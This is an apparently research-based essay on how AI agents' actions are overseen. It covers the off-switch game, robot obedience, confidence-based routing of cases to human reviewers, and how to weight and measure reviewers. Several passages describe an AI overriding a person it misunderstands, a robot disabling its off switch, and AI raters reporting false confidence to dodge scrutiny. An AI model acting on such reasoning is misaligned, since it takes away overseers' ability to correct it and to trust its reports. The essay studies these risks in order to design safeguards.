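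Suppose first that the person never makes a mistake. She allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so asking her is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Without asking, the robot can get at most max(average of *U*, 0), which is never larger. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by letting her stop it, because she does so only when the action would have harmed her.

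This gets more complicated when the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose a harmless action is worth +10 and a harmful one −20. The table compares acting immediately with asking reviewers of different quality, including the typical reviewer and the weak one, who rejects 30% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones.

| Chance that the action is bad | Act immediately | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask the typical reviewer | Ask the weak reviewer |
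|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

When the robot is fairly uncertain, it gains by asking the typical reviewer but not the weak one. When it is nearly sure that the action is good, even the typical reviewer does more harm through needless refusals than good by catching mistakes. Asking her helps only when the chance that the action is bad is above 3.4%. In the running example, asking her helps only when the cost ratio is above 71 to 1, the same threshold that the weighting rule gave for honouring her rejection.

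Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

gain from asking = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *k*

Here *s* is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing an action rises with *U*, and *k* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If her choices had nothing to do with *U*, *s* would be zero and asking her could never help. The paper's example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

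Earlier analyses of the off-switch game mostly assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics. The original assumption may well be a poor fit for reviewers who see a harmful action once a month, since the most harmful commands can look as routine as the rest.

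A designer could make the robot always ask by making it extremely uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot defer more and achieve less. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

In their model, the person is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot that could learn about *U* some other way might do better by disabling the switch, gathering that information and then deciding for itself. A coding agent has many such sources, including test results, documentation and the developer's past choices.

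### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question to a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to infer what she values, then either follows the latest order or does what it calculates she would prefer. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot would obey every order only if the person never made a mistake. If she does make mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. The less reliable she is, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but it also takes longer to appear because the robot learns less about what she wants from unreliable orders.

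In the long run, this robot follows an order only when it is the best one. Her latest order then has no influence in the sense used for voting reviewers, because the robot would do the same thing whatever she said, even if she objected. Her past orders still matter, since they taught the robot what she values.

That result assumes that the robot's model can represent everything she cares about. In simulations where the model left out some of her concerns, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Suppose a coding agent's model of a developer covers speed and passing tests but not customers' privacy. If she refuses to let it copy customer records, the agent's model has nothing to explain her refusal, so the agent treats it as a mistake and may override her even though her judgement was better.

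Extra, irrelevant concerns in the model did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one separately. If the model often fails this check, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the safeguard when concerns were missing and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

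### Who sets the overseer's influence?

All these arrangements make a person's influence depend on a machine's estimates, often those of the machine she is supposed to oversee. Chatrath and colleagues route cases by the confidence the agent reports. If that confidence is too high, fewer of the agent's answers reach a clinician, and she cannot tell which of the others she should have seen. The Gemini models they tested reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, but each was right less than 80% of the time even on the half of cases where it was most confident.

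When a model's confidence determines what people review, they don't see many of its errors, even if the model is fairly well calibrated. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences it judged with high confidence. A system using the 0.62 threshold would not send those to a person. A misunderstanding that makes a model approve a dangerous action can also make it confident in that decision.

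Jain and colleagues raise the worse possibility that future AI raters might sabotage the rating process. Such a model could avoid scrutiny by reporting high confidence, without having to win an argument with its reviewer. The off-switch game gives little reassurance, because it assumes a robot that is trying to benefit the person and is suitably unsure how.

One reply is to have a separate model choose the cases, much as OpenAI's coding agent passes permission requests to a second agent. This helps to the extent that the two models make different errors. If one model refers only half of all harmful actions to the typical reviewer, who stops 70% of those she sees, she stops 35% overall. If a second model also refers half, and its errors are independent of the first model's, 75% reach her and she stops 52.5%. If both models miss the same actions, she still stops only 35%. Two models from the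 same company, trained on similar data, could be closer to the second case.

A company can also set a floor on human control that no estimate can lower. For example, it can require a person to approve every deletion of customer data, however confident the model is. The safeguard tested by Milli and colleagues is such a floor, because it guarantees a period of obedience and a return to obedience if the model of the person looks wrong. Random checks would be a much weaker floor in the running example. A reviewer who saw one randomly chosen action a day from those the model had approved would meet a harmful one at most about once in 1,000 working days, or roughly four years. Floors therefore need to cover kinds of action known to be dangerous, and they can't protect against a danger nobody has thought of.

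The remaining safeguard is to audit the routing rule as a whole. Chatrath and colleagues choose each threshold on 375 cases, freeze it, and test it on another 375 with known answers. The arrangement passes only if the lower bound of the confidence range for its reliability meets the target. One agent, GLM-5.2, needed the least review, at 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the 76% target, but it failed because the lower bound was 72.5%. Better reviewers could not have made it pass, because they saw so few of its cases.

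An audit like this can expose an overconfident agent without anyone having to trust what it says about itself. It assumes that the agent reports its confidence at work as it did in the test, and each new version of the agent needs to be tested again. Someone other than the agent also has to supply the right answers, including for cases the agent would never have sent to a person.

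## Whether unequal weights beat equal ones in practice

Performance weighting and allocation by a model both give some reviewers' judgement more weight than others'. This can produce better decisions than equal weights would only if reviewers differ in accuracy and the differences last, since a weight set in January will apply to actions proposed in June. The employer also has to estimate these differences, which equal weighting doesn't require, and do so accurately enough that errors in the weights don't cancel out the benefit.

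### Bail judges and a risk algorithm

The best evidence that reviewers differ comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention before trial. The judge saw the scores and a written report, and could override the recommendation for any reason. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

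By law, a judge in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A judge may often override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't an error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

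Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, so the misconduct rate among those they released is close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at 100% release. They repeated this for a range of scores.

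By one estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but that share has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be close to zero or above a fifth.

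These figures depend on the line, and without the random assignment, the same records would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. But when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, at least 87% still underperformed. The result also held when they counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more minor misconduct to prevent serious crime.

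### If only the better judges could override

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a weaker group, whose decisions raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and a better group, whose decisions lowered it by 1.5. Overall, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 points, so the better group must have decided about 22% of the cases. If the court had let only that group override the algorithm, and the other judges had followed it at their existing release rates, misconduct would have fallen from 2.4 points above the algorithm's rate to about 0.3 below it. Ending all overrides would have achieved nearly nine tenths of that improvement. Keeping the better group's overrides adds only the remaining 0.3 points, which is probably an overestimate because the researchers sorted the judges using the same cases on which they then compared them.

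Angelova and colleagues found that differences in performance between judges lasted. They split the records of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after allowing for noise. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

A court would have struggled to choose the better judges in advance. Years of experience, a law degree, a past as a prosecutor, political affiliation and frequency of overrides did not predict whether a judge was in the better group. The only useful predictor was a career in the police. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though this estimate is uncertain.

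A judge's own record is a better guide, but a noisy one. The judges averaged about 610 cases each and released the defendant in roughly 500. At a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone can move a rate based on 500 defendants by about three percentage points either way, more than the average gap between judge and algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore warn that their estimates are too imprecise to identify how each judge performs. Their better group includes any judge with less than a 90% probability of underperforming the algorithm, so a judge with an 85% probability would be included.

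The better and weaker judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. After a weaker judge heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, her release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. An employer might be able to train people out of this habit, which could do more good than giving them less weight.

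### Hiring and medicine

Other fields offer less evidence, and most of it concerns overrides in general rather than lasting differences between people. Angelova and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. A high override rate was therefore a sign of worse decisions among hiring managers, though it was uninformative about the bail judges. A 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues found that many doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, did no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

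An employer's reviewers may not vary as much as the bail judges, and a reviewer's override rate may not indicate how good she is.

### Thirty-three expert panels

Even where people differ, unequal weights help only if the employer can estimate them. The fullest test uses Cooke's Classical Model, which weights experts by their answers to calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. When they scored the panels on the same questions that had set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one panel.

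That comparison favours performance weighting, so Colson and Cooke also used *cross-validation*. They set the weights using some of a panel's questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to set the weights using eight and test them on the other two.

| Share of questions used to set the weights | Panels in which performance weighting scored higher | Its typical score relative to equal weighting |
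|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 of 33 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 1.53 |
| All, with no separate test | 32 of 33 | 3.36 |

Performance weighting still outperforms equal weighting, but by less than half as much as it first appeared to. Results varied widely between panels. At the 80% split, performance weighting scored more than seven times as high as equal weighting in one panel and less than half as high in another. Colson and Cooke prefer the 80% split because its weights resemble those an analyst would use in practice. If performance weighting made no difference, it would outscore equal weighting in 26 or more of 33 panels only about once in a thousand times.

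The score in the table multiplies statistical accuracy, which measures how well an expert's stated ranges match the true values, by informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Performance weighting was less statistically accurate than equal weighting on new questions. At the 80% split, its accuracy was 75% of the equal-weight value and its informativeness was double, which gives a combined score 1.5 times as high, close to the 1.44 in the table. Performance weighting therefore scores higher on new questions because its ranges are narrower, and someone who cares mainly about whether the ranges are right might reasonably prefer equal weights.

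A person who approves or rejects an AI's action gives no range, so narrower ranges can't make up for lower statistical accuracy. But statistical accuracy doesn't measure how close an estimate is to the truth. In an earlier test by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe, the performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of predictions on new questions. This result favours unequal weights, and closeness to the truth is nearer to what an employer wants from a reviewer.

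### The dispute over how to test the weights

Robert Clemen, who first asked how the Classical Model would do on new questions, tested it by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, then no significant difference across 40.

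Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weighting. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the record contains equal numbers of heads and tails. The experts deserve equal weights, so their joint forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the joint forecast for tails falls to 32%. The analyst then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Over ten tosses, this makes performance weighting look about a hundred times less likely to fit the data than it is.

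The bias is real, but a critic could answer that it also shows a weakness in the weights. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. An employer with only ten test items per reviewer faces that instability however it tests the result.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, when they applied the model to 58 experts who had made 13 predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. One more answer outside an expert's ranges could cut the accuracy score from 0.93 to 0.53. Across eight groups of experts, equal weighting and most versions of performance weighting had the same median accuracy score, 0.36. The versions with a cut-off for weak experts were more informative and so had higher combined scores, but Hemming and colleagues tested them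 on the same questions that had set the weights. They conclude that there is "no a-priori guarantee of improvement".

The case for equal weights is that individual errors tend to cancel out in a diverse group, 5 to 12 people are usually enough, and nobody has to write test questions. An employer would need to expect a clear gain from unequal weights before giving up these advantages.

### What a lucky record does to a weight

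Berend and Kontorovich show that when an employer has only test results to go on, no rule for turning them into weights is best for every set of reviewer accuracies. The log-odds rule is especially unreliable when test records are short, because the weight it assigns rises steeply as a score approaches 100%.

Suppose three reviewers each judge both harmful and harmless actions correctly 70% of the time, and half of the actions are harmful. They should have equal weights, and by majority vote they are right 78.4% of the time. Their employer tests each of them on ten items. Two get seven right, and the third gets nine by luck. If the employer sets log-odds weights from these scores, the first two get 0.85 each and the third gets 2.20, enough to outvote both colleagues. The panel's accuracy then falls to her own 70%, which is 8.4 points lower than with equal weights.

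A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten cases right, and the chance that at least one of three such reviewers will do so is 38%.

Even a long record may not give a good reviewer a reliable weight. Berend and Kontorovich's analysis implies that a weight becomes reliable only when the record contains a fair number of mistakes as well as correct answers. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time makes three mistakes in 60 items on average, but could easily make one or six. Her weight would then be 4.1 or 2.2, instead of 2.9.

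### Shrinking the weights

One remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each reviewer's estimated accuracy towards a prior, such as the team average. Berend and Kontorovich give the weight as

*w* = log((*α* + *k*) / (*β* + *m* − *k*)),

where *k* is the number of correct answers in *m* test items. The prior acts like an earlier imaginary test with *α* right answers and *β* wrong ones. If it describes how accuracy really varies among reviewers, this rule gives the panel the best possible chance of being right.

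The length of the imaginary test affects whether one reviewer can outvote the others. With one right answer and one wrong, the lucky reviewer's weight falls from 2.20 to 1.61, but her colleagues' combined weight falls to 1.39, so she still outvotes them. With seven right and three wrong, which matches the team average of 70%, her weight is 1.39 and their combined weight is 1.69, so the panel returns to majority rule. Even then, a real score of ten out of ten would give her a weight of 1.73 and let her decide alone. An employer that thinks its reviewers are much alike should therefore choose a longer imaginary test.

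### Capping them

A cap limits the weight one reviewer's vote can carry, whatever her record. On a panel of three, any cap low enough to stop one reviewer from deciding alone brings back majority rule, so caps make more difference on larger panels.

Suppose a fifth reviewer joins four colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, and she scores nine out of ten on a test. Full log-odds weights would let her win whenever at least one colleague agrees with her. A cap might count her vote as two, so that she and one colleague would tie with the other three, and a coin toss would decide. Berend and Kontorovich tested a more cautious rule that weights people by how far their scores exceed one half. It gives the same two-to-one weighting here, because 90% is twice as far above one half as 70%.

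| Rule | Panel's accuracy if she is really right 90% of the time | Panel's accuracy if she is really right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| Her vote counts double | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Full log-odds weights | 91.7% | 76.6% |

Full weights gain 2.7 points if her score reflects real skill and lose 7.1 if it was luck, so they are worth using only if the employer is at least 72% sure the skill is real. If half of all reviewers were right 90% of the time and half 70%, a score of nine out of ten would make the employer about 76% sure, which is just enough. If only one in five were right 90% of the time, the same score would make the employer 44% sure, and it should keep equal votes.

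The cap halves both the gain and the loss, so it never has the best average result of the three rules, but it limits the damage if the employer is wrong about how much its reviewers differ. Caution may sacrifice little even when the differences are real. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture, without proof, that if the accuracies are known, a panel using their cautious rule never does more than about six percentage points worse than it would with the best possible weights.

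### Excluding only the worst

An employer can also drop its weakest reviewers and count the remaining votes equally. It then has to identify very poor judgement but doesn't have to rank everyone else. Suppose three members of a panel of five are right 70% of the time and the other two guess. A majority of all five is right 72.1% of the time, while a majority of the three competent reviewers alone is right 78.4% of the time. A short test can also detect the gap between 70% and guessing much more easily than the gap between 70% and 75%.

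Much of the Classical Model's success seems to come from excluding weak experts. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting scored below equal weighting in six of the 33 panels without the model's cut-off for weak experts, compared with one panel with it. Both counts are based on the same questions that were used to set the weights. They did not test excluding weak experts and then giving the rest equal votes, which would have been a more useful comparison for an employer that distrusts finely graded weights.

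How many reviewers to exclude depends on what would replace their judgement. On a panel, a poor reviewer's colleagues can decide without her. A bail judge sits alone, so without her override the algorithm's recommendation would stand. Excluding every judge who did worse than the algorithm would have removed most of the judges in that court. When a coding agent has only one reviewer, the alternatives are to let the agent act unchecked or to block the action by default. A weak reviewer is better than both only when the harm of wrongly allowing an action, relative to the harm of wrongly blocking one, falls within a narrow range.

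## How long it takes to measure a reviewer when errors are rare

Before an employer can weight its reviewers or drop the weakest, it has to know how often each one catches a harmful action. Only harmful actions provide evidence about that. In the running example, a reviewer sees one every 20 working days, which is 12 or 13 in a 250-day working year.

### How many harmful actions it takes

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m* either way, with 95% confidence, the employer needs roughly

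*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

harmful actions. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much a single verdict depends on luck, and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations either side of the average that covers 95% of a normal distribution. For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of 10 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81. A reviewer has to judge 81,000 actions to meet that many harmful ones, which takes her about six and a half years. Halving the margin would quadruple the wait.

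Comparing two reviewers takes longer still, because luck affects both records. Each of them needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

harmful actions, where the 0.84 gives the employer an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 70% reviewer from an 80% one takes about 290 each, or 23 years. Even the gap between 70% and 85% takes about 118 each, or more than nine years, and by then the company will have replaced the agent many times and probably both reviewers.

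A short perfect record is weak evidence of a high catch rate. A reviewer with catch rate *p* catches ten harmful actions in a row with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.74, so ten catches out of ten show only that her catch rate is probably above 74%. After *n* catches and no misses, the lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. To show that she catches more than 90%, she would need 29 catches in a row, which would take over two years. If she missed one, she would need 46 harmful actions in all.

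Her false-alarm rate is much easier to measure. By the first formula, estimating a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 harmless actions, and she judges that many in 37 working days. Nearly all of her rejections are mistaken, so the employer hardly needs to check which ones were. It can therefore learn within two months how often each reviewer interrupts the agent, but learning how much harm she prevents takes years. A manager could easily end up rewarding reviewers based on their false-alarm rates because those are available.

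Overall accuracy has the same bias, since approving everything scores 99.9%. Raising the typical reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 100% would add only 0.03 percentage points to her accuracy, while cutting her false alarms from 5% to 4% would add about one point. Averaging the catch rate with the share of harmless actions approved gives a fairer comparison, 82.5% for her and 50% for the man who approves everything, but half of that average is still the catch rate, which can be measured only on the rare harmful actions.

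### Harm that nobody observes

All these waiting times hold only if the employer eventually learns whether each action was harmful. But a rejected action never runs, so nobody sees what it would have done. The bail study likewise lacked outcomes for detained defendants. An employer could have an expert re-examine each rejection, or run the rejected action in an isolated copy of the system, but only one in 72 of the actions a typical reviewer rejects would turn out to be harmful. Checking the actions she approves would turn up far fewer, about one harmful action in 3,160.

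When a reviewer approves a harmful action, it runs, but the damage may surface late or never. People notice a deleted database within minutes, while an exposed password may do no harm until somebody uses it. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because its errors surface quickly and programs can check its output. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified practitioner to assess it.

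If only some misses are discovered, the reviewer looks better than she is. Suppose she rejects 70 of 100 harmful actions, and experts confirm all 70. If half of her 30 misses are discovered, her measured catch rate is 70 out of 85, or 82%. If one in five is discovered, it is 92%. More data won't correct this bias. The bias also makes comparisons unfair, since someone who reviews database commands, where failures are obvious, will look worse than an equally good colleague who reviews access to files.

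Breast screening avoids part of this problem. When a radiologist recalls a woman, the equivalent of a rejection, further tests show whether she has cancer. Missed cancers take longer to identify. *ESR Essentials* estimates that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds make up about 15–40% of cancers in screened populations. For *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists scored mammograms from March to June 2019. The researchers obtained follow-up data five years later, in June 2024, and had 315 cancers among 40,829 screening records, or 15 per radiologist.

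Old images can also be re-examined for missed signs, but hindsight affects the result. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) notes that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, and that they depend on whether the person re-examining the image knows that a cancer appeared later. An engineer who reads an agent's log after a command has deleted the database has the same advantage over the reviewer who approved the command.

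*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* followed 192 readers in English breast screening for about two years. The median reader interpreted 3,565 mammograms from women attending a repeat screening. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, the low end of the range that *Look how far we have come* gives for high-income countries, those would include about 29 cancers. The reviewer in the running example judges seven times as many actions in two years and meets 25 harmful ones, so she is about as hard to measure. *Look how far we have come* also says that clinical audits can take several years to gather enough data to classify readers.

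### Planting known errors

An employer can shorten the wait by seeding the queue with errors. At one per working day, each reviewer sees ten in two weeks and 81 in about four months. The employer already knows the right answer, so it learns at once whether the reviewer caught the error. If the reviewer approves a seeded error, the software has to block the resulting action.

Seeding also makes errors more common among the actions the reviewer sees. Her 50 real actions contain 0.05 harmful ones on average, so adding one seeded error raises the rate she sees from 0.1% to 2.1%, about twentyfold. Almost one in four of her rejections would then be right, counting the seeded errors.

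Airports already measure screeners with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards how she did. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airports also use it to keep screeners alert. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before she can resume screening. The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88%.

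Evans and colleagues tried something similar in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The system revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one before then.

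The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in routine work.

That is strong evidence that a test can overstate how many errors people catch at work, but weaker evidence about why. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Each radiologist saw only about eight planted cases there, so the researchers could measure the performance of the whole practice but not of each radiologist.

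### How rarity affects attention

Laboratory experiments can change how often a target appears while holding everything else fixed. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*), people searched artificial images of baggage. Cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). The results prompted much of the later research.

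People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they need more convincing before they report one. Researchers separate the two by calculating *sensitivity*,

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. The typical reviewer's sensitivity is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. A reviewer with the same sensitivity could produce any row of this table, depending on how readily she rejects:

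| Readiness to reject | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions missed a year | Harmless actions stopped a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 1.5% | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Typical | 70% | 5% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| High | 85% | 13% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Very high | 95% | 30% | 0.6 | 15 |

People mostly move up this table when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but did not consistently change their sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results, so the true average could be lower.

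Planting errors in a reviewer's queue may make her more willing to reject, and her score would reflect her behaviour in that queue. If the employer planted errors for four months and then stopped, her catch rate could fall just as the employer began to rely on it. Planting errors permanently would avoid this.

It is hard to say how large the effect would be at one seeded error a day. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point difference in target prevalence, so going from 0.1% to 2.1% should hardly matter. But most of their low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. A reviewer who weighed the evidence perfectly would respond to the odds of harm, which rise twentyfold. By that reasoning, the change could matter almost as much as going from 2.1% to 50%.

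Reading commands may not be much like searching images, either. Caruso and colleagues describe a reverse effect in experiments where people sort items into categories one at a time without learning whether they were right. As examples of a category become rarer, people start counting milder cases as examples. A reviewer who judges commands one at a time and rarely learns what came of them could react the same way, rejecting more harmless commands as harmful ones become rarer.

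People who were told after every image whether they had been right became even less willing to report rare targets than people who got no feedback, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Telling reviewers about each approval that turned out fine might therefore do more harm than good. An employer could give feedback only on the seeded errors instead.

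### Can planted errors make people better?

An employer might seed images just to raise catch rates, if seeding does raise them. Chen and Howe tested whether it does in two simulated versions of breast screening, with mainly undergraduates as participants. In one version, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and participants spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why these images had been added.

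People found more targets with the planted images, but in the more realistic of the two experiments their false alarms also nearly tripled, to about 20% of the images without a target. Their ability to tell images with a target from those without one was roughly unchanged. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was not worth trying in a clinic.

One seeded error a day is a far lower rate. Still, if it raised a typical reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 80% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, then over 200 working days she would stop one more harmful action and about 200 more harmless ones. The employer would gain only if a harmful action were more than 200 times as bad as a needless stop.

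Short bursts of frequent targets have worked better in some experiments. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 baggage-search study in which people judged 1,000 images, 2% of which had targets. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half had targets, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People's miss rate at 2% was then no higher than at 50%, though they raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes this as the only one of the study's seven remedies that worked. Having two people search together was among those that failed, which suggests that a second reviewer may miss many of the same rare errors.

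Bursts have also helped professional screeners. The participants in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) were new security officers. They judged five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, both their sensitivity and their willingness to report a threat rose. Other studies suggest that the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so for the reviewer in the running example it would wear off the same day.

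### Test sets and real practice

A company can instead test reviewers away from the queue, as UK breast screening does. Every screening reader must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Twice a year, the scheme offers a set of 60 cases with far more cancers than usual.

*The Relationship between Mammography Readers’ Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared test scores with three years of screening results for 452 readers in England. Readers who did better on the test generally did better at work. Those who were poor outliers on the test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the other readers.

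A gap that small wouldn't show up in one reader's record. Telling 7.2 from 7.9 per 1,000 takes about 240,000 women for each reader, by the formula for comparing two reviewers. That is well over a century of repeat screenings at the median pace in the English study. The researchers could see the gap only by averaging over many readers, so the result supports using the test to find readers who may need help, but it doesn't show that every outlier is a poor reader.

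*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, a smaller study, compared 41 readers' results on a test set with changes in their real cancer detection around the time they took it. Readers who caught a larger share of the cancers on the test tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.69. So did readers who wrongly flagged more healthy cases, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater willingness to recall women.

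AuntMinnieEurope's *Self-tested QA could become routine for Dutch breast imagers* describes a test set of 60 mammograms, 20 of them with cancer. With only 20 cancers, the score of a reader who detects 70% of them has a margin of error of 20 percentage points either way. The test would still have been an improvement on the feedback the article says Dutch radiologists got from their national auditors, which came every three years and only for whole teams.

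Performance weights depend on reviewers' actual error rates, so a test that only ranks reviewers correctly isn't enough to set them. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study caught 88% of cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory, compared with 70% and 20% in the clinic. Based on the laboratory rates, a "healthy" verdict multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.12/0.73, or 0.16. Based on the clinical rates, it multiplies them by 0.30/0.80, or 0.38. An employer that set weights from the laboratory session would therefore underestimate the odds of cancer after a "healthy" verdict in the clinic by more than half.

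### Getting more out of few errors

A test with a fixed sample size uses more cases than necessary when a reviewer is clearly good or bad. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed *sequential tests*, which stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An employer might only want to know whether a reviewer's catch rate is nearer 70% or 30%. Each catch multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each miss divides them by the same amount. The employer can therefore keep a running count of catches minus misses, pass the reviewer at +4, and fail her at −4.

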